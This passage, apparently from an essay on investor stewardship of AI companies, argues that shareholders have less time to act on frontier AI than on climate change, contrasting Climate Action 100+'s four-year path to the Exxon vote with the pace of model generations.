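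Investors also have less time to act on AI than on climate change. Climate Action 100+ took about four years to get from its launch to the Exxon vote, which was tolerable for a harm that builds up over a century. Frontier developers can go through several generations of models in four years, so investors who moved at the same speed would be negotiating over systems the companies had already replaced.
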